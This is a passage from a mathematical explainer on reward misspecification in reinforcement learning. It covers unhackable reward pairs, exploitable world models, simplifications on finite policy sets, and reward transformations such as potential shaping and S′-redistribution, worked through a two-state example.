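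The two-state example has an inversion between two policies that belong to both sets. The first policy always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 with probability 0.95, so its proxy value is 4.93 and its true value is 4.98. The second always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.98, so its value is 4.95 under both rewards. Both policies have proxy values within 0.1 of the maximum, 5, and take one action with probability at least 0.95 in each state. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

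The true loss here is less than 0.04, because the proxy and the true reward have the same best policy and all policies near it do well under both. When the two rewards have different best policies, a policy that is near-optimal under the proxy can be poor under the true reward. Skalse's post adds that the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy also contains an open set. Keeping training near a trusted policy may limit the damage, but it does not make a pair unhackable. Finite sets, such as the set of deterministic policies, contain no open set, so the theorem does not apply to them.

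### Wrong transition probabilities

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two sets of transition probabilities, such as the real ones and those a planner uses, exploitable if they produce an inversion under the same reward. The mixing proof also works unchanged for non-stationary policies, because the value of a mixture is still the weighted average of the values of the two policies being mixed.

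The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over. It uses one polytope on which both values are linear, but changing the transition probabilities changes the polytope, and the same policy then has different visit counts. The 2026 paper therefore treats value directly as a function of the action probabilities. For a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. Solving the equations by Cramer's rule expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which makes value a rational function. In the two-state example,

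true value = 2 + (5p − 2q + 6pq)/(1 + p + q)

proxy value = 1 + 4p(1 + 2q)/(1 + p + q).

The gradient of such a function at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the value fastest. If some direction raises J₁ and lowers J₂, small steps forwards and backwards along it give two policies that form an inversion. Such a direction exists unless the two gradients point the same way. For the policy with p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (3.25, −0.25) for the true value and (3, 1) for the proxy value. The second components have opposite signs, so changing only q is enough to produce an inversion. Increasing q from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the proxy value from 3 to about 3.10 and lowers the true value from 3.5 to about 3.48.

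The harder case is when the gradients point the same way at every policy in an open set. The proof must then show that the two value functions are equivalent outside that set too. A rational function that is zero throughout an open set is zero wherever it is defined. The paper applies this fact to a determinant that is zero exactly when the gradients are parallel, so the gradients are parallel at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. The paper also shows that the gradients are never zero at these policies, so they cannot switch from pointing the same way to pointing in opposite directions.

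Any two such policies with the same J₁ have visit counts in the same slice of a convex body, so a path connects them along which J₁ stays constant. Since the gradients are parallel, J₂ stays constant along the path too. J₂ is therefore a function of J₁ alone, and it increases with J₁ because the gradients point the same way. By continuity, the same holds for policies that never take some actions.

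By the resulting theorem, if two value functions of this kind are nontrivial and not equivalent, every policy set that contains an open set also contains an inversion. For two rewards in one environment, this is Theorem 1. For one reward and two sets of transition probabilities, it means that a planner's imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two value functions is trivial. Restricting the policies to near-optimal or nearly deterministic ones doesn't prevent this either. The proof relies on the lemma by Skalse and colleagues and on the convexity of visit counts, so it extends their work but doesn't independently confirm it.

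*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that every case of exploitation yields a case of hacking. Suppose that π is better than π′ under the real transition probabilities T but worse under the planner's. Define a new reward as the visit counts of π′ minus those of π, both under T. Under it, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is positive, so the new reward and the original one are hackable. The result is less informative than it sounds, because the negative of the original reward would also rank π′ above π.

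Hacking does not in turn imply exploitation. Suppose one reward gives 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1, and another does the reverse. In the two-state example, π00 has value 2 and π11 has value 0 under the first reward, and the values swap under the second. The rewards are therefore hackable on the set containing just these two policies. A designer can reverse any strict preference by choosing different rewards, but an error in the transition probabilities only changes where actions lead. It cannot reverse the ranking under either reward here, because both policies take the same action in every state and the reward depends only on the action. The example depends on the small policy set, because the transition probabilities matter again for policies whose actions depend on the state.

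Because exact safety is so rare, the paper also considers a tolerance. It calls two sets of transition probabilities ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in value exceeds ε under both. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation distance between the real and the modelled distribution of the next state, taken over all states and actions. This distance is the most by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. The paper proves that no inversion exceeds the tolerance if

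1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)].

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With d = 0.01 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 11, so the guarantee holds for discount factors up to about 0.91. A simpler but stricter condition is that 1/(1 − γ) is less than √(ε/d). By this rule, planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

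## Unhackable pairs over restricted sets of policies

Theorem 1 does not cover finite sets of policies, where the result is different. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if a finite set meets one condition, then for every reward there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first on that set but not equivalent to it. The original statement of the theorem made this condition too weak. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the theorem covers a standard case.

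### Turning a reward until two policies tie

The proof gradually changes a reward R₁ into its negative, −R₁, which reverses every strict preference. Values change continuously with the reward, so a preference must become a tie before it reverses. A finite set of policies contains finitely many pairs, so there is a first moment at which some strict preference of R₁ becomes a tie. Let R₂ be the reward at that moment. It reverses no preference of R₁, so the two rewards are unhackable, and it has a tie that R₁ lacks, so they are not equivalent. On an infinite set there may be no first moment, because any change to the reward, however small, may reverse the preference between some pair of policies whose values are close enough.

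R₂ must also be non-trivial, so the path from R₁ to −R₁ has to avoid trivial rewards. The straight path fails because it passes through the reward that is zero everywhere. Skalse and colleagues use a path that goes around the trivial rewards. When the visit counts lie in a plane, this means rotating the direction of the reward.

In the two-state example, any reward gives each policy the value ax + by plus a constant, where x and y are the visit counts for moving from state 0 to state 1 and back. The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) has the direction (a, b) = (5, −2), about 22° below the x-axis. Rotating this direction anticlockwise produces the first tie at (1, 0), which is the direction of the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). There the value no longer depends on y, and π00 and π01 tie because both have x = 0. On the four deterministic policies, the proxy is the kind of partner that the proof constructs. It is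 also a simplification, since the true reward has no ties there for it to break. Rotating the true reward's direction clockwise instead makes π11 and π10 tie after about 5°.

The same thing happens if we vary only t, the reward for staying in state 1, and keep the other three rewards at 0, 3 and 2. For t strictly between 1 and 7/3, the reward (0, 3, 2, t) ranks the four policies exactly as the true reward does. At t = 1 it ties π00 and π01, and at t = 7/3 it ties π11 and π10, so both rewards are simplifications. For t below 1 or above 7/3, the true reward and (0, 3, 2, t) are a hackable pair. Over all stochastic policies, the pair is hackable for every t except 2, the true value.

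### Policies whose visit counts lie on a line

The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough. On the set containing only π00 and π11, a reward can rank π11 higher, rank π00 higher or tie them, and a tie makes the reward trivial. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either agree completely or rank the policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable.

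A larger set has the same problem if all its visit counts lie on one line. Each policy then has a position c on the line, and its value under any reward is a constant plus c times a slope. A positive slope ranks the policies in one order, a negative slope reverses that order, and a zero slope ties them all. For example, suppose a designer considers ten policies in the two-state example that always leave state 1 and differ only in their probability of leaving state 0. Their visit counts lie on one edge of the kite, so every non-trivial reward ranks them by that probability, in either increasing or decreasing order.

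The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original proof got the dimension of the set of trivial rewards wrong. For two policies, it took this set to have two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards, which would let a path from R₁ to −R₁ avoid it. But a reward is trivial on two policies if it gives them equal value. This is a single equation, so the set has only one dimension fewer than the full space, and every path from R₁ to −R₁ must cross it. With three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, trivial rewards must also satisfy a second, independent equation, so a path can avoid them.

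*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the correction minor, and it hardly matters for deterministic policies. The visit counts of deterministic policies are corners of a polytope, and no corner lies between two others, so no three corners are on one line. The set of all deterministic policies fails the condition only in an environment with one state and two actions.

The paper also shows that the conditions of Theorem 2 do not guarantee an analogous result when the reward is fixed and the transition probabilities vary. Its counterexample has two states and a reward of 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1. One policy earns this reward at every step, another never earns it, and a third always takes action 0 and so earns it only in state 0. If the system is equally likely to start in either state, the third policy ranks strictly between the other two whatever the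 transition probabilities are. A planner therefore ranks the three policies correctly whichever transition model it uses, so no non-equivalent pair of models exists. This rules out a general existence theorem, but it does not indicate a safety problem, because errors in the model cannot mislead the planner in this example. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee an interesting unexploitable pair on a finite set of policies.

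### When a reward has a simplification

The partner in Theorem 2 may break ties of the original reward, which a simplification must not do. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set:

1. Group the policies by their value, so that all policies in a group tie.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of each other policy in the group.
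3. Count how many of these differences, taken from all groups together, are linearly independent. Call this number D′.

Let D be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts (1 for a line, 2 for a plane). A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when D′ ≤ D − 2.

Each difference in step 2 is a change in behaviour that leaves the value under R₁ unchanged. A simplification has to keep every tie, so its direction must be at right angles to all these differences. Such directions form a space of dimension D − D′, which contains both R₁ and −R₁. If the space has one dimension, it contains only multiples of R₁, which are equivalent to R₁, reverse it or are trivial, so none is a simplification. If it has two or more dimensions, we can move continuously from R₁ to −R₁ without passing through zero, and the first new tie on the way gives a simplification.

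Differences that occur in several groups count only once. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that policies can pass on either side for the same reward. This choice may create ties in many groups, but if the change in visit counts is always the same, it adds only one to D′.

The test also works for the cleaning robot if we replace visit counts with the list of rooms cleaned, because value is linear in that list. The robot's rewards are the weights of the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

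| Reward | Ties | D′ | D | Non-trivial simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-state, true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) | none | 0 | 2 | yes, for example (0, 3, 2, 1) |
| two-state, proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) | π00 with π01 | 1 | 2 | no |
| robot, (1, 1.5, 2) | none | 0 | 3 | yes, for example (1, 1, 1) |
| robot, (1, 1.5, 2.5) | kitchen with attic and bedroom | 1 | 3 | yes, for example (1, 1, 2) |
| robot, (1, 1, 1) | all sets with equally many rooms | 2 | 3 | no |

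The last row shows how the two theorems differ. The reward (1, 1, 1) has an unhackable partner, (1, 1, 0), but that partner breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen. Any reward that gives the three rooms equal values has the form (c, c, c), so it ranks the policies by the number of rooms, reverses that ranking or ties everything.

The paper's definition of dimension does not quite fit the theorem. Skalse and colleagues define it as the number of linearly independent vectors in a set. For visit counts this number is one too high, because the entries of each vector add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the vectors lie in a flat space that misses the origin. In the two-state example, the four policies lie in a plane but have three linearly independent vectors of visit counts. With D = 3, the test would wrongly imply that the proxy has a non-trivial simplification. A reward that ties π00 and π01 has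 b = 0, so its values depend only on x, and any further tie forces a = 0, which makes the reward trivial. The proof in the appendix works only with the smaller number, because it assumes that a reward is trivial only if its D-dimensional direction is zero. This is true when D is the dimension of the flat space but not when D is one higher.

Corollary 3 applies the test to a reward without ties. Skalse and colleagues state that such a reward has a non-trivial simplification on any finite set of at least two policies. This is false for two policies, because the only way to simplify the reward is to tie them, which makes the simplified reward trivial. The proof counts linearly independent vectors, and it gets 2 for two different policies even though their visit counts lie on one line. Corollary 3 needs the same correction as Theorem 2. If the visit counts do not all lie on one line, D is at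 least 2 and D′ is 0, so the corollary holds.

With this correction, simplifications on the deterministic policies are common. Two policies with different visit counts tie only if the reward's values satisfy an exact equation, so almost every reward has no such ties. Policies with identical visit counts always tie, but the difference between their counts is zero, so these ties do not affect the test.

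### The orderings of the two-state example

Only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies come from some reward. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that in each of these 12, exactly two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the reward trivial. Both numbers follow from the plane of directions (a, b), where each pair of policies ties along one line through the origin. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, and every direction within a sector gives the same strict ordering. Two rays bound each sector, and one pair ties on each ray. A reward cannot point along both rays at once, so a nontrivial reward can tie only one of the two pairs.

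There are 12 such rays, so 12 further orderings have one tie. The workshop version by Skalse and colleagues gives a total of 24 orderings, half of them with ties, excluding the trivial ordering in which all four policies tie. No non-trivial reward ties three of the policies, because no line of equal value can pass through three corners of the kite.

The two simplifications of the true reward tie its lowest pair, π00 and π01, or its highest pair, π11 and π10. Tying the middle pair, π01 and π11, looks just as harmless, but no reward can do it while keeping the rest of the order. If both have value v, the equation that links the four values becomes

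J(π10) + v = 2 J(π00).

The value of π00 would then be the average of v and J(π10), so π00 could not rank below all the others. A designer who regards two outcomes as equally good may therefore be unable to write a reward that values them equally without changing other preferences.

### Infinite sets without an open subset

Some sets of policies are infinite but contain no open set, so neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 applies to them. Skalse and colleagues show that only some such sets allow a simplification. They take three policies A, B and C, which the true reward ranks in that order from best to worst, and a proxy that ties B and C below A.

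The first set contains A and all mixtures of B and C. By linearity, the proxy gives all these mixtures the same value, which is lower than A's, so the proxy is a simplification. In the two-state example, A is π10, B is π01 and C is π00. The mixtures of B and C are the policies that leave state 1 with any fixed probability and never leave state 0. Their true values range from 1 to 2, and their proxy value is always 1.

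The second set contains all three sides of the triangle ABC. The paper's main version prints the same formula for both sets, but the workshop version by Skalse and colleagues gives the second one correctly and states that it allows only the trivial simplification. The two new sides consist of the policies that always leave state 1 and those that leave both states with equal probability. A policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 2/11 has a true value of 2, the same as π01. A simplification must keep this tie, and in a plane one tie fixes the direction of the reward up to a multiple. A positive multiple reproduces the true order and a negative one reverses it, so only zero remains, as it does for the whole kite, even though the three sides have no area.

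Skalse and colleagues describe their account of infinite policy sets as incomplete. The triangle shows at least that avoiding open sets does not guarantee that a simplification exists.

### Restrictions that make the set finite

Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking in practice, designers must limit the possible policies, limit optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether. Few methods limit the policies to a finite set. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts action probabilities in small steps, so training moves through stochastic policies. A penalty for leaving a reference policy discourages departures but rules none of them out, so Theorem 1 still applies.

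A planner that must return one definite action for each state chooses from a finite set of policies. So does a team that picks one of several finished policies, such as saved versions from a training run or a fixed set of hand-written controllers. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. If the team ranks a fixed list of candidates by proxy value during validation, Theorem 2 applies to the final choice but not to the training that produced the candidates.

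A particular proxy can still be hackable on a finite set. Suppose the system follows one of the four deterministic policies but explores by taking the other action 5% of the time, so there are still only four policies. The noisy version of π01 has true value 2.15 and proxy value 1.20, while the noisy version of π00 has about 1.32 and 1.29. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so the pair is hackable. Without noise, the proxy was safe only because it gave π00 and π01 exactly the same value, and the noise breaks this tie in the wrong direction. Raising the reward for staying in state 1 from 1 to about 1.10 restores the tie, but a designer would have to know the amount of noise to calculate this. Strict preferences are more robust than ties, since sufficiently small noise cannot reverse any of them on a finite set.

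Finite precision does not help either. A computer stores each action probability with a limited number of digits, so it can represent only finitely many policies, but a fine enough grid behaves almost like an open set. If the probabilities in the two-state example must be multiples of 0.1, a proxy of the form (0, 3, 2, t) with t below 2 is unhackable with the true reward only if t is at least 1.57. With a smaller t, the proxy ranks π01 below the policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.1, even though that policy has a lower true value. With multiples of 0.01, t must be at least 1.99, whereas t = 1 was enough on the deterministic policies alone.

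Theorem 2 also doesn't show how to find a safe proxy without knowing the true reward, because its proof starts from that reward. Skalse and colleagues released software that lists all possible orderings and simplifications for a given environment and set of policies, but someone still has to identify the true ordering. An environment with ten states and four actions has about 550 billion pairs of deterministic policies, too many for people to compare one by one. People can compare every pair when there are only a few policies, but they can then often judge the policies' behaviour directly instead of relying on a proxy.

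## Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

By Theorem 1, the only rewards that are unhackable with a given non-trivial reward over all policies are trivial rewards and rewards that order all policies the same way it does. Two rewards can have very different numerical values and still produce the same ordering. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards produce the same ordering exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

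### Scaling and potential shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. Doubling the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) of the two-state example gives (0, 6, 4, 4), which doubles the value of every policy and so leaves their order unchanged. A negative c would reverse the order, and c = 0 would give all policies the same value.

Potential shaping adds hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. A carelessly chosen hint can change the best behaviour. For example, adding a bonus of 5 for every arrival in state 0 makes the worst of the four deterministic policies, π00, the best. π00 always goes to state 0, so it collects the bonus at every step and its value rises from 1 to 11. The original best policy, π10, switches states at every step and collects the bonus half as often, so its value rises only from 5 to 10.

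Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If γ = 0.5 and the potential is 10 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, arriving in state 0 adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the reward. The next step starts from state 0, so 10 is subtracted from its reward. Discounting halves this later subtraction to 5, which cancels the 5 added on arrival.

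The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Over the first T steps, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route.

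The potential Φ = (1, 0) is 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1. Shaping with it adds (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0) to the reward, so the true reward becomes (−0.5, 2, 2.5, 2). Under π10, a run that starts in state 0 receives the extra terms −1, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and so on, whose discounted sum is −1 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 − 0.0625 + … = −1. For a run that starts in state 1, the discounted sum is 0. Each start has probability 1/2, so the value of π10 falls by 0.5, from 5 to 4.5. The values of π00, π01 and π11 also fall by 0.5, to 0.5, 1.5 and 4.

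Adding a constant to every reward is also a case of shaping. A potential of −2 in both states adds 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1 to each reward, which raises every value by 2.

When runs can end, shaping can change which actions are best, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish and the policy may influence where the run ends. If the two-state example stopped after one step, both actions in state 1 would earn 2 under the true reward. After shaping with (1, 0), action 0 would earn 2.5 and action 1 would still earn 2, which breaks the tie. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore requires a potential of zero in terminal states. That requirement rules out adding a constant to every step, which would favour longer or shorter runs.

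### S′-redistribution

The third change, S′-redistribution, applies when a reward depends on the next state, written S′ when it is random. It changes the rewards for the possible next states of a state-action pair but keeps their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which introduced S′-redistribution, studies what can be learned about a reward from data.

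For instance, suppose action 1 in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the system in state 0. A reward of 3 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 3.75 for reaching state 1 and 0 for staying in state 0, since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. A reward of 4 for reaching state 1 and −1 for staying also averages 3, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3. Individual runs can earn different amounts under these three rewards, but the expected return of every policy stays the same.

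Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition with probability 0. In the original two-state example, this is all it can do, because each action has only one possible result. A reward of a million for taking action 1 and landing in state 0 has no effect there, because that transition never happens.

### When two rewards order all policies alike

None of the three changes affects the policy ordering, since they multiply all values by a positive number, shift them all equally or leave them as they are. The harder part of the theorem is proving that no other change preserves the ordering. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had left this question for future work, and Skalse and Abate answered it with linear algebra.

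Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same ordering and are not trivial. The mixing proof of the impossibility result showed that each policy's value then lies the same fraction of the way from the lowest value to the highest under both rewards. So there are numbers a > 0 and b with

J₂(π) = a J₁(π) + b for every policy π.

The difference R₂ − aR₁ is itself a reward, and it gives every policy the value b. Its inner product is therefore the same with every point in the polytope of visit counts, so as a vector it is at right angles to the polytope. We still need to find all vectors with this property.

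After redistribution averages the rewards over next states, a reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so the vectors at right angles to it form a space of |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S| dimensions. Every shaping term belongs to this space because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. A potential consists of |S| numbers, and different potentials give different shaping terms. (If two potentials gave the same term, their difference in each state would equal γ times its average over the next states. Since γ is below 1, the largest difference in absolute value must be zero.) The shaping terms therefore fill the whole |S|-dimensional space, so R₂ − aR₁ is a shaping term, up to redistribution. Skalse and Abate remove the constant b first and then compare spaces of |S| − 1 dimensions, but the argument is the same.

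Shaping terms are at right angles to the polytope because they come from the equations that define it. In the two-state example, flow conservation for state 0 requires

0.5 F(0, 0) + F(0, 1) − 0.5 F(1, 0) = 0.5.

The coefficients on the left are (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0), the negative of the shaping term for Φ = (1, 0). The equation holds for every policy, so a reward with these coefficients gives every policy the same return. State 1 gives a second equation and a second shaping term, (0, 0.5, −1, −0.5), for Φ = (0, 1). The reward has four numbers and the kite has two dimensions, so the only rewards that give every policy the same return are these two terms and their multiples and sums.

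The theorem also shows how much of a reward function doesn't affect the ordering in a given environment. With ten states and four actions, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 values. Redistribution reduces these to 40 averages, one for each state and action, and shaping removes 10 degrees of freedom. The ordering depends only on the ratios between the remaining 30 combinations, since scaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

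### The full list of unhackable partners

Trivial rewards order all policies as the zero reward does, so they are the shaped and redistributed versions of zero. The trivial reward (1, 2, −1, 0), for example, is the shaping term for Φ = (−2, 0). With Theorem 1, this gives a complete list. Over all policies, the unhackable partners of a non-trivial reward R are the rewards

c · R + a shaping term, with c ≥ 0,

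and everything that redistribution can make of them. Rewards with c > 0 are equivalent to R, and those with c = 0 are trivial.

In the two-state example, the partners of the true reward fill half of a three-dimensional space inside the four-dimensional space of all rewards. A reward whose four numbers are drawn from any continuous probability distribution therefore has probability 0 of being a partner. However, a safe proxy's numbers need not be close to the true ones. The reward (0, 5, −2, 0) differs from the true reward in three entries, by as much as 4, and gives −2 for the move from state 1 to state 0, where the true reward gives 2. The two still order all policies identically, because the proxy is the true reward shaped with Φ = (0, 4).

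The meaning of a single number in a reward therefore depends on all the others. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* represents the potential with a neural network and adjusts it to find an equivalent reward that is easier for people to read. In the example, someone might prefer (0, 5, −2, 0) because two of its entries are zero, although the minus sign could mislead a reader who does not know that shaping can produce it.

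A proxy from this list can help training, for instance if a good potential gives feedback earlier. But a designer can only write such a proxy if they can state the true ordering.

### Keeping only the optimal policies

A designer who cares only about the best policies can allow many more changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. A reward R₂ results from such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

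average of R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. The average is over the next state S′.

The function Ψ gives the highest expected return obtainable from each state under the new reward, R₂. In every state at least one action reaches equality, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁.

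The definition shows how to construct such a reward. Ψ can be chosen freely. Each optimal action then has an average reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the average of Ψ over the next states. Every other action can have any average reward smaller than the value this formula gives for that action. With Ψ = 0, each optimal action has an average reward of 0, and every other action has a negative average reward whose size is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

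Shaping can bring any reward into this form by using each state's optimal value under the reward as its potential, which makes the optimal values after shaping all zero. In the two-state example, the optimal values under the true reward are 16/3 in state 0 and 14/3 in state 1, and shaping with these gives (−8/3, 0, 0, −1/3). Multiplying by 3 gives (−8, 0, 0, −1). So the true reward is equivalent to one that penalises only the two mistakes, staying in state 0 and staying in state 1, with a penalty eight times as large for the first.

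This makes the difference between the two demands easy to see. A change that keeps the whole ordering must keep the ratio of 8 to 1. A change that keeps only the optimal policy may replace 8 and 1 by any positive numbers, and these can distort the rest of the ordering badly:

| Policy | True reward (0, 3, 2, 2) | (0, 5, −2, 0) | (−8, 0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 0, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1 | −1 | −12 | −1.5 |
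| π01 | 2 | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| π11 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| π10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rewards in the table are equivalent to the true reward. The last one, (−1, 0, 0, −5), also has π10 as its only optimal policy, but it reverses the true order of the other three deterministic policies.

In the plane of directions (a, b), the rewards with π10 as their only optimal policy fill a sector of about 143°, while those equivalent to the true reward lie on a single ray. This difference grows with the size of the environment. With ten states, four actions and one optimal action in each state, all 40 average rewards can vary independently, within limits, without changing the optimal policy. Changes that preserve the ordering of policies have only 11 degrees of freedom, ten for the potential and one for the scale. For the same reason, when a reward is a weighted sum of features, the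 optimal policy can stay the same despite some errors in the weights.

Counting the possible outcomes leads to the same conclusion. In each state, the set of optimal actions can be any non-empty set, so there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S| possible sets of optimal policies. The two-state example has nine, which correspond to the kite's four corners, its four edges and the whole kite. With ten states and four actions, there are about 577 billion. That is still finite, but Skalse and Abate point out that there are uncountably many policy orderings. In the kite, for example, every direction gives a different ordering.

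### Which demand to make

If an algorithm computes an optimal policy exactly, as linear programming can in a small environment with known transition probabilities, it is enough for the proxy to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. It is even enough that every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true reward. The proxy may break ties among the best policies, because the algorithm needs to return only one of them.

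Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often may not find a globally optimal policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. The proxy (−1, 0, 0, −1) in an earlier example has the same optimal policy as the true reward, but training on it could still halve the true value. The reward (−1, 0, 0, −5) is worse, because it ranks π00, which has the lowest true value of any policy, second among the four deterministic policies.

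An optimality-preserving transformation can make the loss from a serious mistake arbitrarily small, so getting closer to the maximum is not a general solution. Under (−0.01, 0, 0, −5), π10 is still the only optimal policy, but π00 falls short of it by just 0.015. A team that watched only the proxy value could easily mistake the worst policy for a nearly perfect one.

Requiring the whole ordering to match also has a drawback, because it rejects even (0, 3, 2, 1.999), whose inversions are tiny. Neither requirement accounts for the size of an error.

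If adding a fixed term to any possible reward never changes which policies are optimal, it never changes the ordering of policies either. Under the zero reward, all policies are optimal. If they all stay optimal after the term is added, the term is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, so adding it to any reward leaves the ordering unchanged. Transformations that preserve optimal policies can change the ordering of the others only because they may depend on the reward they change.

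### Changes that are safe in every environment

Positive scaling preserves the ordering whatever the transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution. The other changes are safe only under certain conditions:

| Change | Must match the discount factor | Must match the transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| positive scaling | no | no |
| potential shaping | yes | no |
| S′-redistribution | no | yes |
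| optimality-preserving transformation in general | yes | yes |

The table omits the starting distribution because none of the definitions refers to it. The starting distribution affects only how much shaping shifts the values. If every run of the two-state example started in state 0, shaping with (1, 0) would lower all values by 1 instead of 0.5.

Shaping with the wrong discount factor changes a policy's value by an amount that depends on the policy. Suppose the true reward is shaped with the potential (12, 0) and γ = 0.9, but the real discount factor is 0.5. Each arrival in state 0 then earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of the 0.5 × 12 = 6 that would cancel out, a surplus of 4.8. The shaped reward is (−1.2, −9, 12.8, 2), which gives π00 a value of 4.6 and π10 a value of 3.8, so the worst policy under the true reward now has a higher value than the best. With a potential below 10 in state 0,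 π10 would still have a higher value than π00, but the ordering of stochastic policies would change. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, shaping with the wrong one can change the optimal policies, provided that in at least one state the choice of action affects the next state.

Similarly, two rewards related by redistribution may stop being equivalent if the transition probabilities change. In the earlier example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, so a reward of 3 in both cases is equivalent to 3.75 for success and 0 for failure, since both average 3. If the probability of success drops to 0.5, the first reward still averages 3, but the second averages 1.875.

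Potential shaping is the only kind of term that is safe to add to any reward under all transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell and prove it under weaker assumptions. They suppose the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, such as moves through a wall in a maze, and wants a term that is safe in every environment with these limits. Shaping is still the only safe kind if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them.

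A central step of the proof shows that a term is a shaping term if, for each state, its discounted total is the same along every infinite trajectory from that state. The potential Φ of a state is minus this total. The total from a state s equals the term for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state s′, so the term for that step is −Φ(s) + γΦ(s′), the shaping formula. If two trajectories from the same state had different totals, the difference would show in an environment where the system could choose between them.

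Two rewards can order all policies alike in every environment even if they differ by more than scaling and shaping. Skalse and Abate give an example. One reward gives 1 if action 1 in state 0 leaves the system in state 0, 0.5 if it leads to state 1, and 0 for anything else. The other reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Whatever the transition probabilities, both rewards have a positive average for this state-action pair and zero for all others, so the averages of one are always a positive multiple of the averages of the other. If the action leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, the averages are 0.6 and 0.9, and the factor is 1.5. With probability 0.5, both averages are 0.75 and the factor is 1. No single factor works for all environments, so the rewards are not scaled or shaped versions of each other. The result on added terms still holds, because adding the difference between these two rewards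 preserves the ordering of policies for the first reward but not for every reward.

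## Which errors in reward weights change the optimal policy

Designers usually build a reward by listing what matters, such as speed, comfort and safety for a self-driving car, and giving each item a weight. Even when the list is complete, the weights may be wrong. Some wrong weights leave the optimal policy unchanged, while others make a quite different policy optimal.

### Weights and feature totals

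A feature is a function that assigns a number to each state and action. With features f₁, …, fₖ and weights θ₁, …, θₖ, the reward is

R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a).

Since value is linear in the reward, Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, can write it as

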